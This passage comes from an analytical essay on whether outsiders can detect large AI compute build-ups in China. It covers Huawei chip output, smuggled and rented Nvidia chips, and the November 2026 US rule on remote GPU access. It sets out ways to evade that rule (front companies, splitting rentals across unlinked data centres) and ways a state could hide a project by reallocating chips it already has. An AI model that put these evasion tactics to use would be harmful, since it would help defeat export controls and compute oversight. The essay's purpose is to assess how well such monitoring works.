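The Chinese shares could be too low, because a GB300 rack can do about ten times as much agentic work as H100s with the same total performance. If Ascend chips did no better than those H100s, the fleet would need 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as all the 910Cs in the table provide. At Horinger's efficiency, it would then draw 3.7 gigawatts, compared with 370 megawatts if Ascend chips matched the GB300 at the same total performance. The true figure is probably well below 3.7 gigawatts, because Huawei links its chips into large "hypernode" servers, which should help with agentic work.

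Either way, China would need to use far more power and a far larger share of its chips than an American company to run the same number of agents. Cheap electricity and quick construction can make up for the extra power use but not for a shortage of chips. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow.

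A new building in China is therefore weaker evidence of new AI capacity than one in the United States, because its owner may have to wait for chips. TechNode notes that DeepSeek's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. An observer would learn more from watching the factories that make the chips and memory, because their output limits new capacity.

### What outsiders don't know about China

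China's smaller stock of data centres makes concealment harder, but outsiders also know less about it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the original documents are in Chinese. The paper's own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. Both totals include data centres not used for AI.

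Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips were as efficient as the ones at Colossus 2, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, far more than all the Ascend 910Cs sold by March. Many of the smuggled chips are probably older, which would lower the figure. A 10% error in an estimate of that size would equal the compute needed to run the whole fleet of 300,000 agents on modern racks. The real error is likely to be much larger, because there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips.

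Whether a use stays hidden depends on the country's slack and the observer's error. China has little slack, so a foreign government would have a better chance of noticing 133 megawatts missing from China's supply than from America's if it could measure both equally well. But its estimates of China's supply have a large error, and on present evidence that probably matters more than the small slack.

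Chips can also be in one country and their user in another. Epoch's June data include a site in the United Arab Emirates that is projected to have 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. The local company G42 owns the site, and OpenAI is the intended user. Its chips would therefore count as Emirati by location but American by user. The host government might be able to take over the hardware in a crisis, although OpenAI would notice at once.

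### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, which satellite images of China would not show. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a report in the South China Morning Post that this access is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even the 2026 figure exceeds the combined performance of all the Ascend 910Cs in the table.

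In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted this kind of rental. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to avoid existing chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres that were already providing such computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

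"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Measured by processing performance, that threshold equals only about four GB300 racks, which draw a little under 0.6 megawatts. No satellite method comes close to detecting use that small. The threshold would cover the Navier–Stokes run if the run used 33 racks, as it would with a demanding model and prompts of 25,000 tokens. A customer just below the threshold could still generate about 500,000 tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, which is more than the run averaged.

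A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting a few racks in each of many data centres. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so the customer would need unlinked ones. Spreading 980 racks at about four per data centre would take more than 230 of them. The paperwork alone would be hard to hide, and a front company that conceals its Chinese parent seems a more practical way around the rule. Exporters also need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so the rule's effect depends largely on how thoroughly they and the data centres check their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without know-your-customer rules the US government cannot know how China uses this computing.

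Companies that apply for licences under the rule will tell the US government who is renting chips and how many. Companies that bring the work home will need space, power and chips in China. Satellites may detect these, but American cloud hosts won't. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese labs to train models in China and run inference overseas. Training, which benefits most from large sites, would then take place where outsiders can photograph it, while inference, which is easier to disperse, would stay in foreign data centres. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, so evidently many customers had not yet found another arrangement.

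### When chips are scarce

Both of China's foreign sources of Nvidia computing were running short before the rule took effect. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that B300 racks were selling for $2.8 million on the black market. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that demand in China was so strong that Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide.

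The scarcity of chips could make a build-up easier to notice. If the Chinese government ordered a quarter of a year's Ascend chips for a single project, companies such as DeepSeek would get fewer than they expected, and their suppliers, staff and customers would have a reason to talk about it. Black-market prices might rise. The government would also need somewhere to install the chips, and a quarter of the 910Cs sold by March would fill two sites the size of today's Horinger.

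A government in a hurry could instead reallocate chips that companies have already installed, the only quick way to get a large fleet running when chips are the bottleneck. The two busiest sites in China could switch from customers' work to the government's in days, and the vapour above their cooling towers would look the same. The loss would be obvious to the Chinese companies that gave up their chips, but foreigners would see slower services and delayed models, which they could easily blame on export controls.

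An American company has less need to do this, because it can usually buy more chips and add another site to the many already under construction. A state with few chips is therefore more likely to cause visible disruption and less likely to start visible construction. Observers who watch only for new buildings could miss a large secret project in the country where it would take the biggest share of the chip supply.
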